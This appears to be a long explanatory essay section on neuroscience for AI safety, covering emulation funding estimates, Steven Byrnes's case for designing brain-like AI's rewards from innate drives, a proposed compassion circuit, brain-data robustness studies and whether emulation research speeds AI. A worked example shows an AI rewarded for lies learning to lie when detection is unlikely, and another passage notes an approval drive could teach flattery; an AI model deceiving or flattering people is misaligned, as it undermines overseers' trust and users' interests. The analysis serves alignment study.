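### What $100 million would buy now

Spending more on emulation research today might shorten the wait for emulation after AGI. djbinder estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months, or nine days. djbinder got this figure by guessing how many months all the emulation research before AGI would save, then multiplying that by the investment's share of total spending.

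| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation | Share from the extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The result depends mostly on the fourth column, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. djbinder expects the savings to be small because the slowest step, learning how synapses change, probably needs AI close to AGI, which could redo most of the earlier work. The field is also too small to use much money quickly. If five years of research saved six months instead of one, the same $100 million would save 1.8 months.

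The author thinks a few days could matter only if governments had agreed to a moratorium, a worldwide halt to further AI development, and emulation arrived just before the halt collapsed. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the investment saves Δ months. The chance that those saved months make the difference is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

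With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the value is highest when h is one in 12, at about 0.9 per cent. djbinder uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

The author then guesses a 10 per cent chance that emulation would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that a moratorium would be possible. If both hold, the author assumes that having emulation in time would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying all the estimates together implies that $100 million would lower the overall risk by about three in a million.

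If both of the 10 per cent chances were instead 50 per cent, the benefit would be 25 times larger. Smaller grants also look more cost-effective on the author's figures, because $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million.

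## Innate drives and reward circuits as a guide for aligning brain-like AI

Brain maps could help with AI safety even if nobody ever emulates a brain. Steven Byrnes hopes they will help explain how brains produce motives such as hunger, curiosity and compassion. He wants to use that knowledge to design the motives of brain-like AI, a hypothetical AI whose learning and motivation work like a mammalian brain's.

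### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes has developed the argument over several years, and *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* summarises it. Its main steps are:

1. Most of the brain learns. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and some other regions produce useless signals early in life and become useful through experience. Byrnes calls them the learning subsystem and estimates that they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain.
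2. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, mostly runs circuits that the genome specifies. This is the steering subsystem. It controls many reflexes and computes the innate drives and rewards that train the learning subsystem.
3. All human motives, including compassion and the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards.
4. Developers may one day build an AI that learns like a brain. They would have to give it a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to it.
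5. Such an AI could be highly intelligent without human social drives, so it won't have them unless developers put them in.
6. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would reliably make a powerful AI care about people.
7. The human reward function produces compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. Knowing how it does so would give designers a starting point.

For the fifth step, Byrnes relies partly on people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and explain what honour requires without being moved by it. These cases suggest that intelligence doesn't require a normal amount of compassion, but they don't show that it could develop without any interest in people, since a child who ignored other people might never learn to speak. Byrnes allows for this, since he thinks a brain-like AI would need curiosity, and perhaps an innate tendency to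 pay attention to people and language, but not sympathy or guilt.

The best evidence for dividing the brain into parts that learn and parts that produce innate behaviour comes from recent atlases that sort the mouse brain's neurons by the genes they use. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Different parts of the cortex mostly share the same cell types, whereas small clusters in the hypothalamus often have types of their own. The preprint suggests this is because a learning region becomes more capable by adding copies of one design, much as an AI model improves with more parameters, while each innate behaviour needs its own machinery.

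The atlases were produced independently of Byrnes, but he influenced this interpretation of them. The preprint credits him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thanks him for help with the writing. The variety may also have more to do with running the body than with rewards. For example, swallowing requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of the airway. The atlases therefore support the claim that these regions contain many specialised circuits, but they don't show how many of those circuits compute rewards.

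The boundary isn't sharp either. Steering circuits can change at puberty or with an animal's social rank, and Byrnes accepts that assigning some connections to one side or the other is somewhat arbitrary.

### How a reward changes what an animal learns

Suppose a hungry mouse hears a click just before food arrives. V is the reward it predicts when it hears the click, and r is the reward it then receives. The prediction error δ is

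δ = r − V

and the mouse updates its prediction to

V + α × δ

where α is the learning rate. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 and counts food as a reward of 1.

| Click | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Error | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| Fourth, no food | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | about 0.44 |

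The error shrinks as the food becomes predictable and turns negative when expected food doesn't arrive. Some dopamine neurons respond in much the same way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this finding as an early link between brain research and AI.

The last row would look the same if the food had arrived but the mouse was already full, because r would still be 0. The learning rule takes r as given, so another part of the brain has to set it to 1 when a hungry mouse gets food and 0 when a full one does. Byrnes thinks this happens mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

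*We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that researchers neglect the design of rewards. It says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change the result. AlphaZero, a program that masters board games by playing against itself, would become extremely good at losing if its programmers rewarded defeats instead of wins.

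Some bad rewards are harder to recognise. A developer might want to punish an AI for lying, but can only punish the lies that somebody detects. Suppose every lie earns the AI a reward of 0.5, whether or not it is detected, and getting caught subtracts 1. The predicted value of lying will settle around 0.5 − p, where p is the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 80 per cent, lying is worth −0.3 and the AI learns to avoid it, but if it is 20 per cent, lying is worth +0.3. The AI therefore learns to lie when it is unlikely to get caught.

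### The fly's reward circuit

Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's mushroom body, a reward-learning circuit, synapse by synapse. Each smell activates a small share of the circuit's Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons. Some output neurons make the fly approach a smell, and others make it avoid the smell. The connections lie in a series of compartments, each supplied with dopamine by particular neurons. When dopamine reaches a compartment while the fly is smelling something, it changes the synapses there from the active Kenyon cells, usually by weakening them. Tasting sugar along with a smell can therefore reduce the fly's tendency to avoid that smell, making it more likely to approach next time.

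A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk. They respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, outside events, and supply different compartments. The fly appears to learn from many specialised signals instead of one general reward. This fits Byrnes's prediction that a brain needs many teaching signals. He also thinks the fly's brain has the same basic division as a mammal's, because smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate reactions.

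Researchers can use FlyWire's map to trace the inputs to each of these dopamine neurons and work out what information could affect it. To signal a prediction error, for example, a dopamine neuron would need input about the reward and opposing input about the prediction. The map can show whether suitable pathways exist, but researchers know which dopamine neurons signal sugar and which signal punishment mainly from recording them or switching them on in living flies. The fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues also contains these neurons, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn from a reward.

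### Hunger, company and song

Biologists have no comparable map of any mammal's reward circuits. They have learned about innate drives in mice largely from experiments that record chosen neurons or switch them on and off. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* lists studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, the urge to breathe, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation.

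Hunger is among the best-studied drives, partly because of medical interest in obesity. The hypothalamus has separate groups of neurons for hunger and fullness, which inhibit each other. A mouse's need for company seems to have a similar basis. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control this need. Isolation is unpleasant for the mouse and makes it seek out other mice and interact with them more once reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's level of drive with social contact to control mating.

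These studies support the second step of Byrnes's argument, since particular cells in the hypothalamus affect social motives. But besides knowing which cells control a drive, a designer would need to know how the brain detects company, how the need for it builds up and how much contact satisfies it.

Some evidence also comes from people. Patients who received electrical stimulation in the midbrain or hypothalamus have reported despair and shame, and a few became recklessly generous. These cases are unusual, and they don't show which cells produce these effects, because an electrode affects many cells and passing fibres at once.

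Songbirds show that a reward doesn't have to come directly from something like food. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The brain therefore computes the reward by comparing what the bird hears with a memory, and takes into account who is listening. Human social rewards probably require calculations at least as complicated.

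Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he is more optimistic about alignment because maternal instinct gives a baby strong control over a more intelligent mother. Asterisk suggests that Byrnes's framework could turn this idea into a research programme, though still a speculative one.

### A possible circuit for compassion

Compassion is harder to explain than hunger because it depends on learned concepts. The genome can specify a circuit that detects a lack of food, but not one that detects a colleague's disappointment, because each brain learns such concepts for itself and the neurons that will represent them aren't fixed in advance.

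Byrnes first explains how this could work for fear of spiders. A crude innate detector in the brainstem responds to something that scuttles and puts the body on alert. Other circuits learn which thoughts come just before this reaction by comparing their predictions with what happens, much as the mouse did with the click. Eventually a cobweb or the word "spider" can set off the reaction with no spider in sight. Asterisk calls these circuits Thought Assessors, Byrnes's term, and says there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

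In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted in 2024, Byrnes uses similar parts to build a "compassion / spite circuit":

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people activate a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person". Through learning, a thought about someone who isn't present can activate it too.
2. This signal briefly draws attention away from the state of one's own body. If the cortex represents a feeling at that moment, it is probably the other person's.
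3. A predictor that learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure responds to the represented feeling. The steering subsystem thereby receives an estimate of how the other person feels.
4. Another signal marks the person as a friend or an enemy, which determines whether their pleasure is rewarding or unpleasant.
5. The body's level of arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems, makes the reward stronger or weaker.

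In simplified form, the reward is

r = C × A × F × P

C is 1 when a person is thinking about someone else and 0 otherwise. A is arousal, F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and P is the pleasure or displeasure the other person seems to feel. A friend's pain is unpleasant because F is positive and P is negative, while an enemy's pain is rewarding because both are negative. This simplifies Byrnes's proposal, since he expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, and he thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself.

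The circuit would also make people want to be liked. It is especially active when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. If they seem pleased, they are probably pleased with you, so you learn to seek their approval. Byrnes expanded on both effects in November 2025. *Social drives 1* covers what he calls "Sympathy Reward", and *Social drives 2* covers "Approval Reward", which he connects to enforcing norms and seeking status.

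A commenter on the second essay objected that a desire for approval could keep a norm going but couldn't start one, and noted that people enforce even harmless norms, such as rules of fashion. The reply was that some social patterns may begin for reasons that aren't social, and the desire for approval then keeps them going. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any norm could have started that way.

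Nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and learned predictors but much less confident about particular social drives, and he calls his account of those drives "oversimplified at best". His best guess is that the first signal comes from a cell group in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. To look for the signal, he suggests that a laboratory could identify the brainstem's face detector, list the cells it connects to, and test them one by one. A complete wiring map would make this list much easier to compile.

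Beren Millidge, another researcher who works on both AI and the brain, argues that empathy needs no special circuit and arises naturally when a brain learns to predict rewards. In his view, someone else's pain resembles one's own, so a prediction learned from one's own pain carries over to theirs. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu.

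This disagreement greatly affects how useful brain maps would be to AI developers. If Millidge is right, an AI that learns from rewards might acquire some empathy without a designed social drive, and developers have less to learn from the hypothalamus. If Byrnes is right, developers will have to build empathy in deliberately. Finding a group of cells that makes animals respond to others' feelings, without affecting how they respond to their own, would favour Byrnes's view.

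### The proposal to map five mammals

To study these circuits, Adam Marblestone and Payne proposed the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative in their essay for IFP. It would map the complete wiring of five brains over five years. The brains would come from a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Marblestone and Payne call these "five species", but there are four. They chose the animals for their different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies.

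Circuits that all five animals share would be candidates for basic mammalian drives, while differences might help explain why a vole bonds with one partner. The plan has a milestone for each year:

| Year | Main result |
|---|---|
| 1 | images of 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | complete map of a male mouse brain, labelled by cell type and neurotransmitter |
| 3 | labelled reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
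| 4 | three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers search for steering circuits |
| 5 | final data, and access for outside users |

The schedule gives no date for the female mouse. It also requires a fiftyfold increase in volume between the first and second years. In 2024, E11 Bio gave itself five years to reach a whole mouse brain. A tree shrew's brain is several times larger than a mouse's, so a budget based on the mouse may not cover one.

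Marblestone and Payne ask Congress to provide the $150 million by adding $30 million a year to the National Science Foundation's budget. Both have ties to E11 Bio, so they have an interest in the outcome. They argue that companies won't pay for open data that their competitors could use, and that universities aren't suited to employing dozens of engineers on a single five-year project.

It is unclear whether Congress has acted on the request. The first 11 grants from the NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme also total about $150 million over five years, but they don't fund this proposal.

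Comparing a prairie vole's brain with a mouse's would reveal many wiring differences that have nothing to do with bonding, because the animals also differ in diet, habitat and much else. A closely related vole that doesn't form pairs would be a better comparison. With only one brain of each kind, researchers would also struggle to separate differences between species from differences between individuals or errors in the maps. For example, an apparent sex difference in the fly's sense of smell disappeared when researchers checked a third brain.

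Individual variation is still a smaller problem here than for emulation. A map of the cortex largely records what one animal has learned, but if Byrnes is right, a map of the hypothalamus mostly records circuits that the genome builds in every healthy member of the species. Researchers could then learn a good deal about the other members from one animal's map.

### From a wiring map to a reward function

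The chemical signals that wiring maps miss probably matter more for drives than for vision. The new atlases show dozens of neuropeptide systems, many of which start in steering cells and act on receptors throughout the brain. The oxytocin neurons that took decades to model are in the hypothalamus. Byrnes therefore hopes for maps that also show neuropeptides and their receptors. The five-mammal plan includes labels for neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help because researchers could look up which peptides a cell type normally uses.

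Researchers could not read a reward function directly from a brain map, even one with every molecule labelled. In the formula for compassion, the map might show how the cells for F and P connect, but not that F stands for friendship or P for someone else's pleasure. To learn that, they would have to record the cells in living animals and change their activity. Byrnes describes the goal as readable "pseudocode", an outline of a program that fits people's behaviour, the evolutionary reasons for it and the cells that carry it out. He expects wiring maps to speed up this work, not replace it.

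Mice may also be a poor guide to people. Rats in a maze have chosen the arm that helps another rat, and rats have freed trapped companions, but only ones they felt friendly towards. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites both results but offers a simpler explanation than the proposed circuit. Rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, which other rats find rewarding. Byrnes has found no clear evidence either way on whether rats plan to harm rats they dislike. He also worries that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Studying five small mammals could show researchers how brains build social drives in general and still miss the features that matter most in people.

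A more basic objection is that people with normal drives also lie, steal and kill. Byrnes's theory predicts some of this, since the same circuit makes a friend's suffering painful and an enemy's suffering pleasant. Developers would therefore not want to copy the circuit unchanged. They might try to remove the pleasure at an enemy's suffering, but nobody knows how the rest of the circuit would behave without it. The desire for approval is risky too, because an AI that wanted people to like it could learn to flatter them. Byrnes seems to share this caution. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he says he didn't mean to suggest that giving AI this drive would definitely solve alignment.

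*Reward Function Design* presents human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. That is a fair point, but the evidence comes from people who live among others of similar ability and usually need their help. It is weak evidence of how an agent far more capable than everyone around it would behave. Innate drives can also fail in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. A taste for sweet food was useful when sugar was scarce, but now contributes to obesity. An advanced AI would face unfamiliar conditions almost from the start.

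The proposed compassion circuit has one advantage over the punishment for lying. An AI can avoid that punishment by hiding the lie from observers, whereas the circuit's reward depends on what the brain believes about another person's feelings. Someone who knows that a friend's smile is forced would get little satisfaction from it. An AI with a similar reward would have less reason to fake evidence of how people felt, though it might still avoid learning how they felt or try to change what pleased them.

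### If advanced AI descends from language models

Today's leading AI systems are based on large language models, which first learn from a vast amount of text. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour with further training, part of which uses rewards. Byrnes expects language models to stall before they become AGI, and researchers to return to the kind of AI he has in mind, agents that learn mainly from rewards and their own experience. He expects superintelligent AI of this kind in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come earlier or later than that.

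If Byrnes is wrong about this, most of the case for mapping innate drives weakens. In his talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes says his work may be much less useful if AGI doesn't use model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how the world works and plans with that knowledge. Asterisk likewise accepts that his model has little to say about AI safety if large language models are enough. Both still consider the work a sensible precaution, because nobody knows which kind of AI will succeed. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete is growing rapidly, with no clear sign of the stall Byrnes expects, so brain-like AI looks less likely to arrive first.

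Some of the argument may apply to language models anyway. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* notes that rewards play a growing part in training these models. Often another language model calculates the reward by comparing an answer with written principles. The commenter thinks few researchers study how different rewards would change a model's values. The example of punishing only detected lies also applies to language models, since developers can reward or punish only what they or their software can observe.

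The biological details are much harder to transfer. Byrnes's compassion circuit works because a brain learns to predict its own pleasure and pain, then uses the same predictor for other people. A language model has no obvious equivalent of that predictor. It learned about feelings from what people wrote, so it can often describe how someone feels without using any reward of its own. To build a version of the circuit, developers would first have to give the model something that functioned as its own pleasure and pain, and they couldn't work out what that should be from a map of a vole's hypothalamus.

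## Other uses for AI safety, and the risk of speeding up AI

Some proposals for using neuroscience in AI safety don't involve giving an AI an animal's drives. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) reviewed eight proposals in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, including emulation and the study of reward circuits. Three of the others could apply to the kind of AI that developers already build: copying the robustness of animal vision, training models on recordings of brain activity, and borrowing neuroscientists' methods for working out what a network does. The team includes Marblestone and Payne, who proposed the five-mammal map, so some of its members have a stake in neuroscience proving useful, but the review reports weak results as well as strong ones.

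### Copying the robustness of vision

An image classifier can fail on a picture that looks normal to a person. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network, ResNet-50, confidently labels a microwave because someone has changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and they have found similar weaknesses in language models. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate these pictures and train the network to classify them correctly. This takes a lot of computing and only partly works. Even for small, simple images, the most robust networks took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, and they still do worse than people.

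One explanation is that a network learns any pattern that predicts the right label, including faint ones that a tiny change can destroy. Evolution may have favoured visual systems that rely on less fragile features. Several groups have therefore trained or designed networks to label images correctly while processing them more like an animal's visual cortex does.

| Recordings used | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
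|---|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex | ResNet-18 | random noise | 22.5% |
| 188 neurons in a higher visual area of macaques | CORnet-S | weak adversarial attack | 20.9% |
| 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | ResNet-50 | strong adversarial attack | 37.1% |
| 458 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | VGG-19 | distorted images | 9.0% |

The largest gain came from giving the network a first stage modelled on the macaque's primary visual cortex. But most of these studies compared their networks with ordinary networks that had no defence. For AI safety, adversarially trained networks are the better comparison.

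Mineault and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. This "teacher" had learned to recognise digits, each represented by a string of 40 numbers, through adversarial training. A "student" network then learned by reducing

L = (1 − β) L_class + β L_RSA

L_class measures how far the student's labels differ from the teacher's. L_RSA measures how far the two networks differ internally in which inputs they treat as similar, and β sets the balance between the two. (The team reports values of β up to 300, which would reward wrong labels, so the printed formula is probably not quite what they ran.)

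With the least training data, a student that learned only from labels classified 45 per cent of the attacked digits correctly. Training it to match the teacher's internal activity raised this to 62 per cent, but adversarial training raised it to 68 per cent. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. Even one point may be useful, since developers might otherwise need about twice the computing to gain it.

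Real brain recordings would probably help less, because they are noisy. When the team repeated the experiment with small photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. A good model of visual cortex, such as the one Wang, Fahey and colleagues built for mice, could filter out some of this noise by predicting each neuron's typical response.

These experiments suggest that brain data can make an image classifier more robust, though probably not as robust as existing defences can. The networks are much smaller than today's leading AI systems, so the gains may not carry over. None of the four studies in the table used a wiring map. A map might help explain why the brain's features are robust, but researchers would first need to show adversarial images to living animals and record how their neurons respond.

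### Training AI on brain recordings

Developers usually train AI on what people write, say or choose. A model can learn to give the same answers as people by a different method, then fail when the situation changes. Recordings of a person's brain activity might contain information about how the person reached an answer, and about states that may not show in their behaviour, such as intent or malice. Mineault and colleagues suggest training models to match both people's answers and their recorded brain activity.

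The best result they describe comes from Moussa and colleagues, who used functional MRI scans of people listening to stories to adjust three families of speech model (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper). The adjusted models' internal activity matched activity in the brain's language areas more closely, and the models relied less on low-level features of sound. They also did better at tasks that depend on meaning, such as recognising speech and identifying sentence types.

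This is good evidence that brain scans contain information a speech model can use, but better speech recognition doesn't make a model safer. A study closer to alignment used scans of people making moral decisions to adjust large language models. It found no effect, possibly because it had too little data. As of November 2024, Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration of training on brain data that was directly relevant to AI safety.

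Speech and other behaviour are also cheaper sources of data than brain recordings. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at no more than 10. The best functional MRI system in the team's survey extracted 6.95 bits a second, and the best system using electrodes in the brain extracted 13.33. One project scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*. At 6.95 bits a second, 50 hours would yield about 156 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the text used to train language models.

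Asking people can bring some of the same benefits as recording their brains. In one experiment, people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it, and researchers trained vision models to attend to those parts. The models became more resistant to some adversarial attacks. Brain data are most likely to be worth collecting where people can't explain their own thinking or have a reason to hide it. Researchers would still have to establish which brain activity reflects malice, for example, before training a model on it.

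### Reading artificial networks

AI developers can inspect every connection in a model and still not know how it reaches an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a network uses from its connections and activity. Some of their methods closely resemble older ones from neuroscience.

In one well-known example, researchers looked for the images that most activated each unit in an image-classifying network and found some units that seemed to respond to curves. They then showed these units curves of different shapes and orientations, as a neuroscientist would with cells in visual cortex, and found a family of detectors that responded most to similar curves at different angles. Finally, they set the connections of such a circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. Neuroscientists can rarely test an explanation this thoroughly, because they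 can't rebuild a piece of brain.

Language models are harder to read because most of their units respond to several unrelated things. Estimates of the share of units with a single clear meaning range from 0 to 35 per cent. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. Neuroscientists had already used similar methods on brain activity. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to check what it does. When they strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of the AI model Claude, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

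There seems to be no clear documented case of anyone using a connectomics tool to interpret an AI model, though a minor one could easily have gone unnoticed. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues listed connectomics among the methods that AI researchers had "seldom applied". The nearest case is probably that of Ding and colleagues, who found a wiring pattern in mouse cortex and looked for the same pattern in an artificial network. They did this to understand the mouse rather than to check an AI.

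A likely reason is that connectomics is mainly about discovering a network's wiring, which AI developers already know for their own models. Its cutting machines, segmentation software and proofreading all serve that purpose. The methods for analysing a finished map might be more useful, such as comparing it with rewired versions or calculating how strongly one neuron could influence another.

Even these might need a lot of adapting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats a language model as a graph whose points are usually its main components and, following earlier work on language models, defines a circuit as a small part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. Each component adds its output to a shared channel that all later components read, so almost any component can directly affect any later one. A typical neuron inside the fly's brain has only about a dozen partners in each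 direction. A fly map therefore rules out most direct influences before anyone does an experiment, while a language model's graph rules out few.

Brain mapping has clearly adopted tools from AI. Neural networks trace neurons through microscope images, and *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) applies language models to FlyWire and the male fly map to work out what circuits do.

### The argument that emulation research does harm

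Brain research could also make AI more dangerous by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* sets out this argument in detail. Its author expects research towards a human emulation to do harm until it succeeds completely, which is unlikely. The argument has four main steps:

1. A brain has many parts and processes, and some are much harder to model than others. Researchers will understand them one at a time.
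2. Long before a whole emulation exists, there will therefore be partial ones, such as a highly accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or the knowledge needed to make one.
3. If the partial emulations contain little of what makes human brains so capable, the project is still far from its goal. If they contain a lot, AI developers can use them.
4. It is easier to build something capable than something with a human's values, so developers will probably get the abilities first.

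The author sees problems with several ways to avoid this. A secret project would probably leak. A team that tried to copy a brain without understanding it would still have to test its methods on small pieces, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. A team could leave out the slow processes by which neurons learn, but the author, like Byrnes, thinks the result would add little to existing language models.

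A team might also use machine learning to fill in what it can't measure. One objection is that this makes an emulation more capable without making it more human. FlyGM, the trained controller for a simulated fly, is a small example, because it makes the fly walk well even though many of the controller's connections probably have the wrong sign.

The third step is the least certain. A faithful model of part of a brain may be useless to an AI developer, because it may be slow, depend on the rest of the brain or do something that existing software does better. The author accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got far enough. That could be right, but it means the historical record can't count against the argument. Some investors evidently think the brain has more to offer. According to the author, the company Flourish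 has $500 million and is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

### How much $100 million might speed up AI

djbinder's 2026 memo on emulation gives much more weight to history. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI exists would bring that AI forward by about a day. Let F be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, T the number of years until advanced AI, and S the yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Neuroscience as a whole then saves F × T years, and the investment is responsible for its share of the spending:

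time saved = (F × T) × $100 million / (S × T) = F × $100 million / S

T cancels out. With longer to wait, neuroscience contributes more in total, but the $100 million becomes a smaller part of the spending.

To estimate F, the memo sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience contributed to them. Two had a strong connection to neuroscience, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Five had a weak connection, and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. djbinder puts neuroscience's contribution at a generous 20 per cent over the whole history, 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The memo's average estimate for the future is 3 per cent.

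| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AI arrives earlier | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The spending figures are uncertain. This calculation uses $1–2 billion a year, but the same appendix elsewhere gives $2–4 billion for similar research, which would roughly halve the result. The main text gives $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience, which would raise the result to about two days.

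A bigger problem is that the formula treats emulation research as average neuroscience. The argument for net harm is that emulation research is unusually likely to uncover the algorithms behind human intelligence. If it were ten times as likely to do so per dollar, the formula would give about eight days.

An average of 0.8 days is also consistent with a small chance of a large effect, such as a one-in-2,300 chance of bringing advanced AI forward by five years. The memo does include a sudden breakthrough, with a 20 per cent chance per decade of an insight from neuroscience that saves five years, which is equivalent to the 10 per cent in the "high" column. The estimate is still a good reason to doubt that a single grant of this size would matter much, but it is weaker evidence about a programme costing tens of billions, which a human emulation would probably need.

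### Byrnes's exception for wiring maps

Byrnes largely agrees that a project aimed at human emulation would do harm, but thinks wiring maps are different. In his view, the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and its wiring mostly records what that algorithm has learned. A map of it would be like a list of a trained AI model's weights, which contains the results of training but doesn't directly include the rule that produced them. What an animal already knows is of little use to AI developers, whose language models already contain a great deal of knowledge, so the dangerous discovery would be how a brain works out something new.

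Byrnes adds that researchers have already examined the cortex's repeating circuits in detail in thousands of small studies, so mapping a whole brain is unlikely to reveal much more about how those circuits learn. By contrast, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he says researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries, so maps could speed up the study of innate drives far more than the study of learning. He also thinks developers can build advanced AI without working out which rewards make it kind, so progress on that problem shouldn't bring such AI much closer.

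Some of this reply is well supported. The mouse cell atlases fit his contrast between a fairly uniform cortex and a varied hypothalamus and brainstem. MICrONS is also a partial test, since IARPA funded it in the hope of improving machine learning. Its main results so far describe how mouse cortex is wired and responds to images, not a new way for machines to learn.

But nobody has shown that the cortex has one main learning rule, or that researchers couldn't infer the rule from enough wiring. MICrONS covers only a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. The post also leaves open whether human cortex differs enough from a mouse's to suggest new ideas. The exception also becomes weaker as maps become richer, because molecular labels and recordings from the same animal would help researchers understand drives but could also help them work out how synapses change. A project could reduce this risk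 by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem in such detail, but the five-mammal plan covers whole brains.

Byrnes accepts that even his ideal mapping project might bring advanced AI slightly closer, but thinks progress on alignment would justify this. The post's author cares more than Byrnes about delaying advanced AI, and doubts that funders can tell which research is safe, since people have often justified work that sped up AI by saying it would help alignment. The author also suspects that research on rewards is safe partly because it avoids the hardest problem, how a mind's values stay stable as it becomes more intelligent.

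Researchers could begin to test Byrnes's view of wiring on artificial networks, without using a brain. They could train many networks with different learning rules, give another team only the finished connections, and ask which rule produced each network. If the team usually identified the right rule, a detailed map of the cortex would look riskier than Byrnes thinks. Failure would be less informative, because a real brain may contain traces of learning that an artificial network lacks.
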